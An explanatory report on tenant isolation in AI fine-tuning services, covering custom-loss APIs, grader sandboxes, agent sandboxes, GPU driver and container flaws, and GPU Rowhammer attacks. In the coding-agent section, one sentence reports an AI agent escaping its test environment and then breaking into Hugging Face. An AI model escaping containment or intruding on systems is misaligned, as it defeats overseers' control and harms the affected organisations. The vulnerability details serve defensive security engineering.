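Customers of Tinker, the training-step API from Thinking Machines, can pick a built-in loss by name. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* lists cross-entropy, the standard loss for learning from examples, and two losses for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning losses work for many custom rewards because they accept an "advantage" for each token, a positive or negative number that encourages or discourages it. A program on the customer's machine scores the answers, turns the scores into advantages and sends only the advantages.

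For anything else, the customer writes a Python function. Its input is the log-probability of each target token, meaning the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token it should have produced. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and −2.0 means a probability of about 14%. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes the exchange, in which the function never leaves the customer's machine:

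1. The customer's machine prepares the examples.
2. Tinker runs the model forward on them and returns the log-probabilities.
3. The customer's function computes the loss L from those numbers.
4. The customer's copy of PyTorch computes the gradient g, which gives, for each token, how fast L would rise if that token's log-probability rose.
5. Tinker runs the model again and computes the weight gradients from a surrogate loss, the sum of each token's g times its log-probability.

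The surrogate and the real loss have different values but the same gradient. Write ℓᵢ for the log-probability of token i and w for any weight in the adapter. A change in w affects L only by changing the log-probabilities, so the chain rule gives

dL/dw = Σ (∂L/∂ℓᵢ)(dℓᵢ/dw) = Σ gᵢ (dℓᵢ/dw)

The surrogate is S = Σ gᵢℓᵢ. Tinker treats each gᵢ as a fixed number, so

dS/dw = Σ gᵢ (dℓᵢ/dw)

which is the same sum.

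Suppose an example has two target tokens with log-probabilities of −0.5 and −2.0, and the customer's loss is the sum of their squares. Then L = 0.25 + 4 = 4.25. The slope of a square is twice the number, so g = (−1, −4), and the surrogate is (−1)(−0.5) + (−4)(−2.0) = 8.5, double the real loss. If increasing a weight raises the first log-probability by 0.3 per unit and the second by 0.1, the slope of L with respect to that weight is 2(−0.5)(0.3) + 2(−2.0)(0.1) = −0.7. The slope of the surrogate is also (−1)(0.3) + (−4)(0.1) = −0.7. Training uses only the slope, so the difference in value doesn't affect it.

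Tinker can do this with its existing cross-entropy loss, which multiplies each log-probability by a token weight and flips the sign. *Tinkex.Training.CustomLoss*, North-Shore-AI's documentation for an independent Tinker client, shows that the client sends −g as the token weights. In the example above, the server would receive token weights of 1 and 4 and process what looks like an ordinary supervised batch.

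Fireworks AI uses the same method in its training API. One of its sample losses is for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers where one is preferred. The loss compares the two answers, so the customer's function needs both at once. With the sample's strength setting of 0.1 and a model that training hasn't yet changed, g is −0.05 for every token of the preferred answer and 0.05 for every token of the rejected one. The server receives these numbers with their signs flipped and can process the answers as separate examples.

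The method also keeps some of the customer's data on their own machine. When a loss runs there, the only inputs to it that go to the server are the target tokens and token weights, according to Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*. For instance, if the loss compares the model with another company's model, the other model's probabilities stay with the customer.

### What the method costs and what it can't express

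This approach requires an extra forward pass. Thinking Machines says it uses 1.5 times the computation of a single built-in call and can take up to three times as long, a delay it attributes to how the service schedules operations. The factor of 1.5 makes sense if a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, since the service runs three passes instead of two.

A custom loss can use only the log-probabilities of target tokens and any data the customer has locally. It can't penalise values inside the model's layers or keep the new weights close to the old ones. It can't easily use the model's full set of probabilities either. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, those would be 150 million numbers, or 600 megabytes at four bytes each, while the target log-probabilities take four kilobytes.

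As a compromise, Tinker allows several targets at one position. The documentation's example trains a model on a multiple-choice question by requesting log-probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D, then rescaling them so the four probabilities add up to one.

The surrogate is correct only for the weights that produced the log-probabilities. Tinker runs a customer's requests in order, so an optimizer step can't run between the two passes, but every update needs a new exchange. Methods that need the gradient of a gradient don't work, because the server treats g as a constant. Customers also can't write their own update rule. They choose one of two optimizers and set its parameters.

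A customer who needs any of this must wait for the provider to build it in or use a code-accepting service. The *TrainingClient* reference also mentions a newer option, in which a customer creates a "loss handle" and the server can run the loss in one pass. The reference doesn't say what form the loss takes there. If the trainer ran the customer's Python, Tinker would be a code-accepting service for those customers, and its shared pools would need much stronger isolation. A restricted formula language would avoid that.

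### What the server still has to check

A malicious customer can bypass Thinking Machines' client and send any numbers. Each array arrives as a list of values with a declared type and shape. As with uploaded datasets, the server has to check that declared sizes match the data and that every token number falls within the vocabulary. It must also limit the number of targets per position.

Token weights are harder to check because almost any value can be legitimate. In ordinary supervised training they are 0 or 1, but a surrogate needs fractions, large numbers and negative numbers. The server can reject infinity and "not a number" values, but it also has to check its own results. A token weight of 10³⁸ is a valid 32-bit floating-point number, but multiplying it by a log-probability of −20 exceeds the format's maximum of about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If a gradient overflows, the service should discard it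 before the optimizer uses it.

Some errors pass every check of this kind. *OpenTinker* (Zhu and You, 2026) describes an open-source system similar to Tinker and notes that a token can legitimately have an advantage of zero. Software that finds the trainable tokens by looking for nonzero advantages would therefore silently corrupt the batch. The paper's system sends an explicit list of the tokens to train on.

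Requests also refer to stored files. A Tinker customer can load a checkpoint from a path such as "tinker://run-id/weights/checkpoint-001", or use an access token to load one from another account. The server has to check ownership or the token each time, as with file IDs on a data-only service.

An API customer also chooses the order of the calls, and can request an optimizer step before any gradient exists or a checkpoint while a batch is running. A data-only service reads, trains and saves in a sequence that its developers tested.

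Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026) describes an open service that accepts Tinker's calls. The service validates each call, queues it and looks up a record that fixes the base model, the adapter's rank and the layers it changes. Each trainer works on one adapter at a time. When it switches, it saves the old adapter with its optimizer state and accumulated gradients, then loads the next set. Only one training session can write to an adapter's state, which prevents some of the mix-ups possible when a batch contains several customers' examples.

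The design has spread quickly. *JoyNexus* (2026) describes a similar service for robot-control models and lists several others for language models. Together AI's *Client SDK Overview* describes a client compatible with Tinker's API.

On all of these services, the tenant boundary depends on the code that parses requests, the records linking customers to adapters, and the provider's fixed training operations. Customers control more of the numbers than they do on a data-only service, so they can reach a flaw in one of those operations a little more easily. But as long as losses run on the customer's side, the provider's machines never run customer-written code.

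### Scoring answers in a sandbox without a GPU

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a loop in which the platform samples several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and the platform updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A Tinker customer runs this loop and the grader on their own machine. OpenAI, whose fine-tuning service is closing, runs the loop itself, so it needs a way to use the customer's grader.

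One way is for the service to accept a short Python script. The script must contain a function that takes the model's answer and the matching dataset row and returns a number. OpenAI's *Graders* gives the limits on these scripts, and Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives nearly identical ones for its Foundry platform.

| Limit | OpenAI | Microsoft Foundry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
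| Code size | Under 256 kB | 256 KB | Uploads of large programs |
| Network | None | None | Attacks on other machines, and sending data out |
| Run time | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | Endless loops |
| Memory | 2 GB | 2 GB | Exhausting the host's memory |
| Disk | 1 GB | 1 GB | Filling the host's disk |
| CPU | 2 cores | 1 core | Crowding out other scripts |

Customers can't install libraries. Both companies supply the same sixteen packages, mostly for mathematics, data tables, text comparison and chemistry. PyTorch isn't among them, so a grader script can't use it to load a malicious checkpoint. The package versions date from 2025, but outdated libraries add little risk because customers can already run their own code.

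Secrets aren't safe in the sandbox even without network access, because a script can leak them through the score. OpenAI lets customers run a grader on a test answer and see the reward. A script that found a password could encode six characters of it in one number between 0 and 1. If the service reports scores at full precision, seven test runs would reveal a 40-character password.

The limits apply to each run, and a job has many runs. Grading four answers to each of 1,000 prompts takes 4,000 runs per pass through the dataset. If every run used two cores for the full two minutes, one pass would take 267 core-hours. Microsoft pauses a job when its costs, including grading, reach $5,000, but applies no further cost limit if the customer resumes it.

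The trainer needs only the score from the sandbox. OpenAI treats an exception or an invalid number as a score of 0, while Microsoft fails the job if the grader raises too many exceptions.

This design still relies on the sandbox to separate customers from one another. Their scripts run on the provider's hardware, and neither company's guide explains how it isolates one script from the next. An attacker who escaped the sandbox could reach whatever else was on that machine, so the machine should hold no model weights and no credentials for the training system. An escape would then expose other customers' graders and some of their data, which is serious but much less than a shared trainer holds.

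### When a formula is enough

Many graders need no code. OpenAI offers text comparison, scoring by another model, and a "multigrader" that combines several scores with a formula, such as 0.5 * compliant + 0.5 * explanation. A formula can use the names of the customer's graders, five arithmetic operators and eight functions, including min, floor and log. It cannot loop or open a file.

This is safe only if the provider writes its own interpreter for the language. Passing the formula to Python's *eval* would be quicker to build, but *eval* runs any expression, so customers could submit code through the formula field. OpenAI's *Alpha*, the reference for its grader-testing calls, lists separate errors for a formula that doesn't parse and for an unknown variable, which suggests a purpose-built parser. Even a correct interpreter has to limit the size of its results, because 9^(9^9) has about 370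 million digits in exact integer arithmetic. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic overflows immediately instead.

Formulas and text comparison can't grade every task correctly. In an example from Microsoft's guide, the model must put arithmetic signs between the digits 1 to 9 to make 100. The dataset lists one solution, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 * 9. But 1 * 2 * 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 * 9 also makes 100, and a text comparison would mark it wrong. A Python grader can calculate the result instead. If it does this by passing the model's answer to *eval*, the sandbox runs text that the model wrote as well as the customer's script.

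### Calling code in the customer's own account

Amazon Bedrock customers run their graders outside the fine-tuning service, in AWS Lambda, which runs small programs on demand. The customer gives the fine-tuning job the function's identifier, which is the only field in the setting, according to AWS's *LambdaGraderConfig*. The identifier can have at most 512 characters and must match a fixed pattern containing a region, an account number and a function name.

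The training job calls the function using a role that the customer granted. AWS's *Access and security for Amazon Nova models* shows the permission that the customer adds to this role so it can call a named function. The sample policy has wildcards for the region and account number, which a careful customer would replace with specific values. The function runs under a separate role, so if a grader calls another model, only the function's role needs permission for that call.

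AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* describes the data that Bedrock exchanges with a customer's reward function on Lambda. Bedrock sends an ID, the conversation with the model's answer, and extra fields from the dataset such as a reference answer. The function returns the ID, an overall score and a list of named metrics. Lambda stops a function after three seconds by default, but the customer can raise this limit to 15 minutes.

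The function can also do things that OpenAI's sandbox forbids. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* says that the function can call outside APIs when used with those models, which use the same format, so a customer could, for example, check answers against a live database.

An attacker gains little from taking over such a grader, because it runs with permissions that its own customer chose. Bedrock still has to parse the reply, confirm that each score is a finite number and match the IDs to the answers it sent. Metric names are free text and need the same care as run names. Lambda also runs many customers' code, so AWS still has to isolate that code, but Lambda is designed to run customers' programs and is a better place to do this than a machine that holds Nova's secret weights.

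Microsoft's endpoint grader gets scores by calling a web address. Microsoft recommends it for graders in languages other than Python and for cases where scoring requires access to the correct answers. It is in private preview and Microsoft hasn't published the API, so the exact contents of a request aren't public, but each request must include at least the model's answer.

OpenAI built something similar for training agents, which are models that use tools over several steps. In the talk *Agent Reinforcement Fine Tuning* (2025), Hang and Zhou of OpenAI's fine-tuning team explain that the model calls the customer's tools at public internet addresses during training. After each complete attempt at a task, OpenAI calls the customer's reward address. All calls from one attempt share an identifier, so the customer's server can record what the model did and use that record in the grade. InfoQ's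 *OpenAI at QCon AI NYC* (2025) describes a finance example in which a model searched, listed and read documents through the customer's tools.

A web address is riskier for the provider than a Lambda identifier, because a customer could enter the address of a server inside the provider's network. Datasets with image links allow the same attack, called server-side request forgery. The provider should make the calls from a separate relay that can reach the public internet but not its internal systems, and the relay should check the destination again after any redirect. The relay should also limit how long each call can take and how large a reply it accepts.

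Customers also take on a risk because their tools have to accept requests from the internet. Without authentication, anyone who finds a tool's address could search the same documents.

A callback to the customer's server leaves less on the provider's side of the tenant boundary than any other way to use a customer's grader in a provider-run training loop. But training then depends on that server, and a slow grader can leave expensive GPUs idle.

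### When the model writes code too

Training a coding agent adds another source of untrusted programs. The agent might write a file, run it, read the error message and try again, and a training run repeats this thousands of times. If the provider's machines run the agent's commands, those commands need the same isolation as a customer's script, because the customer chooses the prompts and could ask the model to repeat a malicious command. Even an honest customer's model can do harm that no one asked for. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July had first escaped its test environment.

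*RL training*, a guide from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, shows a common arrangement in which the program that calls the model runs outside the sandbox. When the model outputs a request to run a command or read a file, the program passes the request into the sandbox and returns the output as text. Each attempt at a task gets its own sandbox, which keeps its files and installed packages between steps. In the sample code, each command has 30 seconds to finish, and the reward is 1 if a test command succeeds at the end.

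Separate sandboxes matter even when one customer owns all the attempts. Hang and Zhou describe how Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, started a virtual machine for each attempt so that shell commands in one couldn't affect another. Otherwise, one attempt could repair a file and a later attempt could get credit for the repair.

An agent's sandbox usually needs more freedom than a grader's because it lasts for many steps and the agent may have to install packages, which is awkward without a network. A provider can allow connections only to a copy of the package library that it hosts. The key that creates new sandboxes has to stay with the program outside the sandbox, or code inside could start thousands more at the customer's expense. That program should also cap how much output it accepts from a command.

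A training-step API lets the model provider avoid hosting any of this. One of CoreWeave's examples can use Tinker for training, so the loop can run on the customer's machine and the commands in CoreWeave's sandboxes, while the weights stay with Thinking Machines. Code that escaped from a sandbox would land on a CoreWeave machine, separate from the adapters of Tinker's other customers. CoreWeave's own customers would still depend on that sandbox being secure, because CoreWeave runs other people's code.

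## What must separate the machines that run customers' code?

A provider that runs customers' scripts, graders and agents' shell commands should assume that some of this code is hostile. The training framework can't contain a customer who is already running code, so the separation has to come from the layers beneath it: the operating system's kernel, the GPU driver, the virtual machine and the physical server.

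### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

An ordinary container is a group of processes that can see only part of the machine. The processes have their own files and network, but they send their system calls, or requests to the kernel, to the same kernel as every other container on the machine. Linux has several hundred system calls, and a serious bug in the kernel code that handles any call the container may use can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, a guide to isolation in the company's container service, describes shared clusters and clusters that run untrusted code as more exposed, and its examples include a company that lets users upload and run code.

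gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program written in Go, a language that prevents most memory-corruption bugs. It reimplements Linux's system calls and answers the customer's program itself. It makes a limited set of its own requests to the real kernel, but according to gVisor, it never passes the program's calls straight through. An attacker therefore needs a bug in gVisor's kernel, then another bug in the few parts of the host kernel that gVisor can still reach.

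A microVM is a small virtual machine that boots a full Linux kernel for one workload. If a customer's program compromises that kernel, it still can't reach other customers, because they don't use that kernel. To reach them, the program has to exploit a flaw in the virtual machine monitor, the host software that runs the virtual machine and imitates its disk and network card, or in the processor's separation of virtual machines.

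For a grader that needs no GPU, either option works well. Training code needs a GPU, which adds software that a customer's program can attack.

### Flaws in the software that attaches the GPU

A container can't normally use the host's GPUs. Many AI services use NVIDIA's Container Toolkit to provide access by adding device files and driver libraries while the container starts. Part of the toolkit runs on the host with high privileges and handles files from the container image, which the customer supplies on many code-accepting services. Wiz, a cloud security company, found a critical flaw in the toolkit in 2024 and another in 2025.

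The 2024 flaw, CVE-2024-0132, arose because the toolkit checked file paths inside the image but used them later, when they could point somewhere else. A malicious image could therefore make the host's files appear inside the container, and from there Wiz was able to take full control of the host. At some cloud providers, an attacker could use the flaw to take over a whole cluster that several customers shared.

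NVIDIA's first patch didn't fully fix the vulnerability, so a provider that installed only that patch would have stayed exposed. The remaining flaw is CVE-2025-23359, and version 1.17.4 of the toolkit fixed both flaws. Wiz withheld the technical details until that release.

The 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was simpler. A privileged setup step on the host inherited environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) from the customer's image. Some of these settings change which code a program loads, so an image could run its own code as the host's administrator. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the danger as greatest at services that run customers' containers on shared GPU machines. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266*, an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw, which affects all earlier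 versions. Operators who couldn't upgrade could switch off the setup step.

Both flaws took effect before the customer's program started, when many of the container's restrictions weren't yet in force, so locking down the running container would not have helped. The customer had to control the image to exploit them, so a service that accepts only a Python script and supplies the container itself is harder to attack this way, as long as customers can't also choose a base image or add build commands.

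gVisor didn't stop the 2024 flaw either, because the toolkit did its work on the host, outside gVisor's kernel. Wiz confirmed that the host's files could end up inside a gVisor sandbox, although the final step to full control didn't work unchanged on some Linux distributions. Wiz concluded that "containers are not a strong security barrier" and advised providers to put at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization, between customers.

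### What gVisor doesn't protect

Once the container is running, the customer's code uses the GPU through NVIDIA's driver. In an ordinary container, it can send requests directly to the part of that driver that runs in the host's kernel. GPU drivers are very large, and one in Linux has more than three million lines of code. *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (Metzger, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) describes "a seemingly endless tide" of reported vulnerabilities in GPU drivers.

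gVisor can't reimplement this driver the way it reimplements Linux's system calls, so it forwards the requests to the host's driver. The design document, gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), lists extra isolation between GPU workloads as a non-goal, beyond what the driver and hardware already provide. Google Cloud's current guide says that gVisor "doesn't mitigate all NVIDIA driver vulnerabilities" but still protects against flaws in the Linux kernel.

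gVisor's documentation explains the sandbox's limits most fully for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which gVisor supports in a similar way to NVIDIA cards. According to *TPU Support*, the sandbox allows only listed driver requests. If the driver has a bug in how it handles one of them, a program inside gVisor can trigger that bug just as a program in an ordinary container could. The sandbox also doesn't check the chip's memory transfers. Liu (2023), answering a question about NVIDIA cards on the project's mailing list, confirmed that gVisor adds no hardware isolation of its own.

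gVisor is still a large improvement over an ordinary container, because a training program uses much more of Linux than the GPU driver. It opens files, starts processes and uses the network, and gVisor answers those calls itself. But a provider that relies on gVisor alone has a tenant boundary that runs partly through NVIDIA's driver.

### Moving the driver into the virtual machine

GPU passthrough assigns a whole physical card to one virtual machine. The host's driver releases the card, and a driver inside the virtual machine runs it. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* documents an experimental version for the company's sandboxes. This version requires a GPU that nothing else is using.

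Passthrough makes most driver flaws harmless to other customers. A customer who exploits one takes over the kernel of their own virtual machine, where they may already be the administrator. Under the two-condition test, the customer can still reach the flaw but no longer gains excess authority by exploiting it.

The arrangement depends on the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can use. A GPU reads and writes main memory without going through the processor. If there were no IOMMU, a customer who controlled the GPU could make it copy data out of another customer's virtual machine.

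The customer can also attack the card itself, because the customer's kernel now sends it commands directly. *GPU Security*, a 2024 wiki page on passthrough, reports tests in which a guest could put its card into a state that locked up the host's kernel on one machine and suddenly suspended the entire host on another. NVIDIA cards since the Maxwell generation let only signed firmware (the software built into a device) change the most sensitive settings. The wiki describes that mechanism as too complex and secretive to audit in a reasonable time, and notes that researchers have broken slightly older versions.

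Support for passthrough varies between products. Google's container service offers microVMs but doesn't let them use GPUs or TPUs, so its customers have to use gVisor for sandboxed GPU work. This restriction is specific to Google's product and doesn't apply to microVMs in general. Google builds its microVMs with the open-source Kata Containers, and that project's *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* explains how to pass NVIDIA cards to Kata virtual machines with a different virtual machine monitor.

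### Memory left on the card

When a training job ends, its weights, gradients and examples may remain in the GPU's memory until something overwrites them. The next customer's program could request that memory and read it before writing anything to it. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists work in which researchers recovered web pages and language models' responses from GPU memory in this way.

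A card that writes a terabyte per second can overwrite 80 gigabytes of memory in less than a tenth of a second, but the customer must not control the software that does it. When several containers use the host's driver, that driver can clear memory before giving it to another program. With passthrough, each customer controls the driver in their own virtual machine and could change it to skip the clearing. The host therefore has to reset and wipe the card itself after one virtual machine shuts down and before the next one starts.

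### Sharing one card between customers

Giving each customer a whole card can be wasteful. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in Cloud*, a survey of how cloud companies run language models, note that fixed assignments often leave a card's processors idle while its memory is full, or the reverse. There are several ways to share a card:

- **Time-slicing:** programs take turns on the whole card, while their data may all stay in its memory.
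- **NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS):** programs from several users run on the card at the same moment.
- **Multi-Instance GPU (MIG):** the hardware divides certain server cards into partitions, each with its own share of memory and processors.

Google Cloud tells customers not to use time-slicing with its sandboxes because the GPU doesn't fully isolate programs that share it. Some research systems even put different users' GPU programs in one address space, where one program can directly overwrite another's arrays.

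A shared card can also leak information through side channels, which are signals, such as timing, that reveal something about another program's work. For example, if a program's memory accesses slow down only when its neighbour is busy, the delays show when the neighbour is working. *GPUThor* lists studies in which attackers extracted model details while two programs took turns on a card, and others that used the fast links between the GPUs in one server. It also cites a 2023 study that found weaknesses in the isolation of MIG partitions.

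These attacks need the attacker's program to run on the victim's card, on a card linked to it, or in a neighbouring partition. A cloud service that gives each customer whole cards, with no active link to anyone else's, rules out most of these attacks. The measurements also tend to reveal less than a full copy of memory would, such as a model's structure rather than its training data. Providers of small, cheap tuning jobs are the most exposed because they would save the most money by sharing cards.

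### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge that slowly leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row of cells about thirty times a second. Reading one row very rapidly disturbs the rows next to it and can flip a bit there before the next refresh. This effect, called Rowhammer, threatens isolation because an attacker can corrupt a victim's memory by reading only the memory beside it.

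*GPUHammer* (2025), the first demonstration on NVIDIA's cards, reports only eight bit flips across four memory banks of an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some clouds also rent out. The tests found none on an A100 server card or an RTX 3080 laptop card.

A few bit flips can be enough if they land in the right place. A GPU's page tables record which memory each program may use. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed a page-table entry on the A6000 and got access to all the memory on the card. Their program, which shared the card by time-slicing, then copied secret keys from another program's cryptography library. It also cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to 0% by altering one instruction in a library that PyTorch uses.

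The attack then took over the computer that held the card, even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU lets the GPU write to some memory that belongs to its driver, and the researchers used those writes to make the driver corrupt the kernel. The attacker therefore takes over whichever kernel runs the driver. In an ordinary container, and presumably in gVisor, that is the host's kernel, which every customer on the machine shares. With passthrough, it should be the kernel of the attacker's own virtual machine, although the researchers didn't test this.

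*GPUBreach* worked with error correction (ECC) switched off. These cards can store an extra byte with every 16 bytes of data, which lets them repair one flipped bit and detect two. NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on, and for about a year that was an effective defence because the known attacks caused too few flips to defeat it.

In August 2026, *GPUThor* showed that Rowhammer attacks on GPUs can cause errors that ECC can't repair. Earlier attacks spent much of their time on decoy rows that divert the chip's built-in protection, while the new one spends more on the rows that cause flips. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, up to 23,500 times as many as *GPUHammer* did. Across four banks on each card, 387 of the 16-byte blocks had two flips and two had three. ECC can't repair a block with two flips, and it can treat three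 flips as a harmless error and "correct" the data to a wrong value.

With ECC on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error stops every program on the card and forces a reset. The researchers also gained administrator rights on the host despite ECC, in under two minutes after about four days of preparation on that particular card. One of their two methods also required the IOMMU to be off.

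### Does this affect training in the cloud?

Rowhammer affects some cheaper cloud jobs, but nobody has yet shown it on the cards that do most large-scale training. The conditions in the published work are narrow:

| Card tested | Memory type | Bit flips found |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | GDDR6 | Yes, up to hundreds of thousands per gigabyte |
| A10 | GDDR6 | None |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | None |
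| L4, L40, RTX 2000 to 6000 Ada | GDDR6, newer generation | None |
| A30 | HBM2 | None |
| A100 | HBM2e | None, in the weaker 2025 tests |

Large training runs mostly use server cards with HBM, a faster kind of memory stacked beside the processor. These tests found no bit flips in those cards, but that doesn't prove the cards are safe, because a different pattern of reads may get past their memory's protections. A 2025 notice from NVIDIA suggested that several generations of its cards could be affected, including its Hopper and Blackwell server chips.

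Some cloud customers have the vulnerable cards. *GPUThor* tested A4000, A4500 and A5000 cards through a cloud provider that did not let customers turn on ECC. *GPUBreach* found two providers that left ECC off by default on A4000 and A6000 cards. Such cards are attractive for tuning small models with LoRA.

The attacker also needs to run their own GPU code in a precise pattern. Customers who can only send a dataset, or call four fixed operations through a training-step API, have no obvious way to do that. So Rowhammer is mainly a problem for services that accept code, and the risk to other customers is greatest where they share a GPU or a host kernel with the attacker.

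Even with passthrough, a hostile customer can damage the provider's hardware by causing memory errors. The GPU permanently replaces a memory row after each uncorrectable error, and after eight in one bank, that bank has no spare rows left. The next error there marks the card as faulty. Researchers reached that point on an A6000 within 18 hours. Providers can watch for sudden rises in corrected errors, but the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

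According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August, and the researchers planned to release their code on 15 November 2026. OSG (2026), a group that supports shared research computing, passed the guidance on to its members and noted that the attack has no CVE number. A provider that tracks only numbered vulnerabilities would have missed the attack.

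### When a job spans several machines

Large jobs run on many servers, and their GPUs exchange gradients at every step. To do this quickly, they use RDMA, which lets one machine write directly to another's memory without involving either machine's kernel. RDMA traffic therefore bypasses the network rules that normally keep containers apart.

*Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem of separating containers' network traffic on Isambard-AI, a British research supercomputer. Kubernetes, the software that manages the containers, filters ordinary network traffic but not RDMA traffic. Without changes, all containers on one server share the same access to the fast network card, so the network can't tell their traffic apart.

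The network's switches can separate customers by a number attached to every packet, delivering each packet only to machines in the group with that number. The team installed modified drivers that give each container its own number, tied to an identifier that the container can't change. Users request this separation by adding a line to their job's description. A commercial service would have to apply it to every job automatically, because an attacker has no reason to request it.

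A provider that uses gVisor may not be able to offer every GPU feature. Google's version, for example, doesn't support RDMA. This makes gVisor a better fit for tuning jobs that run on one machine than for large training runs.

### One's own virtual machine or one's own server

Providers often tell customers that a job runs on its "own" machine. This can mean a virtual machine, which has its own kernel but may share a physical server with other customers' virtual machines, or a physical server that no other customer uses until the rental ends.

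According to AWS's training documentation, SageMaker instances run on shared hardware, while an AWS e-book describes them as "single-tenancy" instances. Both can be true if "single-tenancy" means that two customers never share a virtual machine. The documentation is the better guide to the physical arrangement because it mentions the hardware explicitly. On this reading, Amazon's virtualization layer separates SageMaker customers from one another, and it is a much stronger barrier than a shared kernel.

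Job size also affects whether customers share a server. A customer who rents all eight GPUs in an eight-GPU server probably has no neighbours, whatever the tenancy label, while a customer who rents one GPU may have several.

AWS, Google and Microsoft all rent out whole physical servers for ordinary virtual machines. AWS and Microsoft call them dedicated hosts, and Google calls them sole-tenant nodes. Their managed training services may not be able to use these servers. A hospital whose rules forbid shared hardware would need to check that the training service can use them, or run its own training software on a dedicated server. Google's guidance on gVisor and microVMs is for a different buyer, such as a start-up that rents machines from Google to run its own customers' code.

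| Arrangement | What hostile training code can still attack | Where the GPU driver runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel, the GPU driver, the toolkit that attaches the GPU | Host, shared with other customers |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor's kernel, the driver requests it forwards, the toolkit | Host, shared with other customers |
| MicroVM or virtual machine per job, with passthrough | The virtual machine monitor, the processor, the card's firmware and memory | Inside the job's virtual machine |
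| Dedicated virtual machine per customer | The same layers; also the customer's own other jobs | Inside the customer's virtual machine |
| Dedicated physical server | The provider's management systems, and firmware that the next customer will use | On the customer's server |

Keeping a customer's dedicated virtual machine running for weeks avoids starting a new one for each job. But if one experiment uses a malicious public model, the model's code can stay on the machine and read the next experiment's data. This matters most for large companies, where a single customer may include hundreds of employees whose projects should be separate.

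Dedicated servers have a similar problem when they pass from one customer to the next. A customer with full control of the hardware may be able to change the firmware on the GPU, network card or main board, and wiping the disk doesn't undo that. The provider has to verify or reinstall the firmware before renting out the server again. A customer in an ordinary virtual machine has far fewer chances to alter firmware.

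### What stronger isolation costs

gVisor adds a delay to each system call, but training makes few of them for the time it takes. Suppose a training step lasts half a second and makes 100 driver requests, and gVisor adds five microseconds to each. The step would take 0.1% longer. This fits the claim of "near-native performance" for GPU work in gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, though that is the project's own description and comes without a figure for training. The cost is higher for programs that read many small files, as image training often does. Google recommends microVMs for that kind of work, which doesn't help if the same program needs a GPU.

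Google reports that its gVisor sandboxes start in under 200 milliseconds, while its microVMs take one to two seconds and use a quarter of a processor core and 130 mebibytes of memory. That memory is about 0.1% of what the weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up. A virtual machine's overhead is therefore tiny for a training job, although a virtual machine with a GPU also has to load the driver before work can start.

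Start-up time matters more for graders. Grading four answers to each of 1,000 prompts in fresh sandboxes requires 4,000 starts. One after another, these would take about 13 minutes with gVisor, at 200 milliseconds each, or 67 to 133 minutes with microVMs. Running 100 graders at once would cut even the longest time to little more than a minute.

Turning on ECC probably adds more overhead than either sandbox. On cards with GDDR memory, it uses about 6% of the memory and slows some programs by up to 10%, which helps explain why some providers leave it off. *GPUThor* shows that ECC is a weaker defence than it seemed, but without it even a single flipped bit goes uncorrected.

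Confidential GPUs offer more protection than passthrough alone. They work with processors that encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that even the provider's host software can't read it. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes a set-up that passes such cards to Kata's virtual machines. The encryption would also help against another customer who had taken over the host, since they would see only encrypted data.

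The extra work in confidential mode comes mainly from encrypting the traffic between processor and GPU. A training job keeps its weights on the card and sends little across that link at each step, so the slowdown should be modest unless the job keeps moving data back and forth. The closest figure from 2026 is a loss of up to 10.7% in GIFT's stronger version, but that was for serving models, not training them. *GPUThor* cites a 2025 analysis which found that the communication between processor and GPU can still leak some data in confidential mode.

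## How have customers' jobs reached other customers' data?

In most public cases where someone got from one customer's job to other customers' data on an AI service, the job could already fetch a powerful credential or connect to an internal service that required no password. They didn't have to break the kernel, the GPU driver or a virtual machine. The flaws in NVIDIA's container software are the main exception.

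Security researchers found nearly all of these cases by signing up as customers and testing what their own jobs could reach, and they told the provider before publishing. Their findings show what an attacker could have done. Two other cases were real intrusions, both at Hugging Face.

### Credentials that a job could fetch

In 2024 Wiz tested Hugging Face's Inference API, which lets people try out models on the company's machines. The researchers uploaded a private copy of a well-known small model whose pickle file they had altered to run their code when loaded. Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files and labels the dangerous ones, but it still ran them because many of its users share models in that format.

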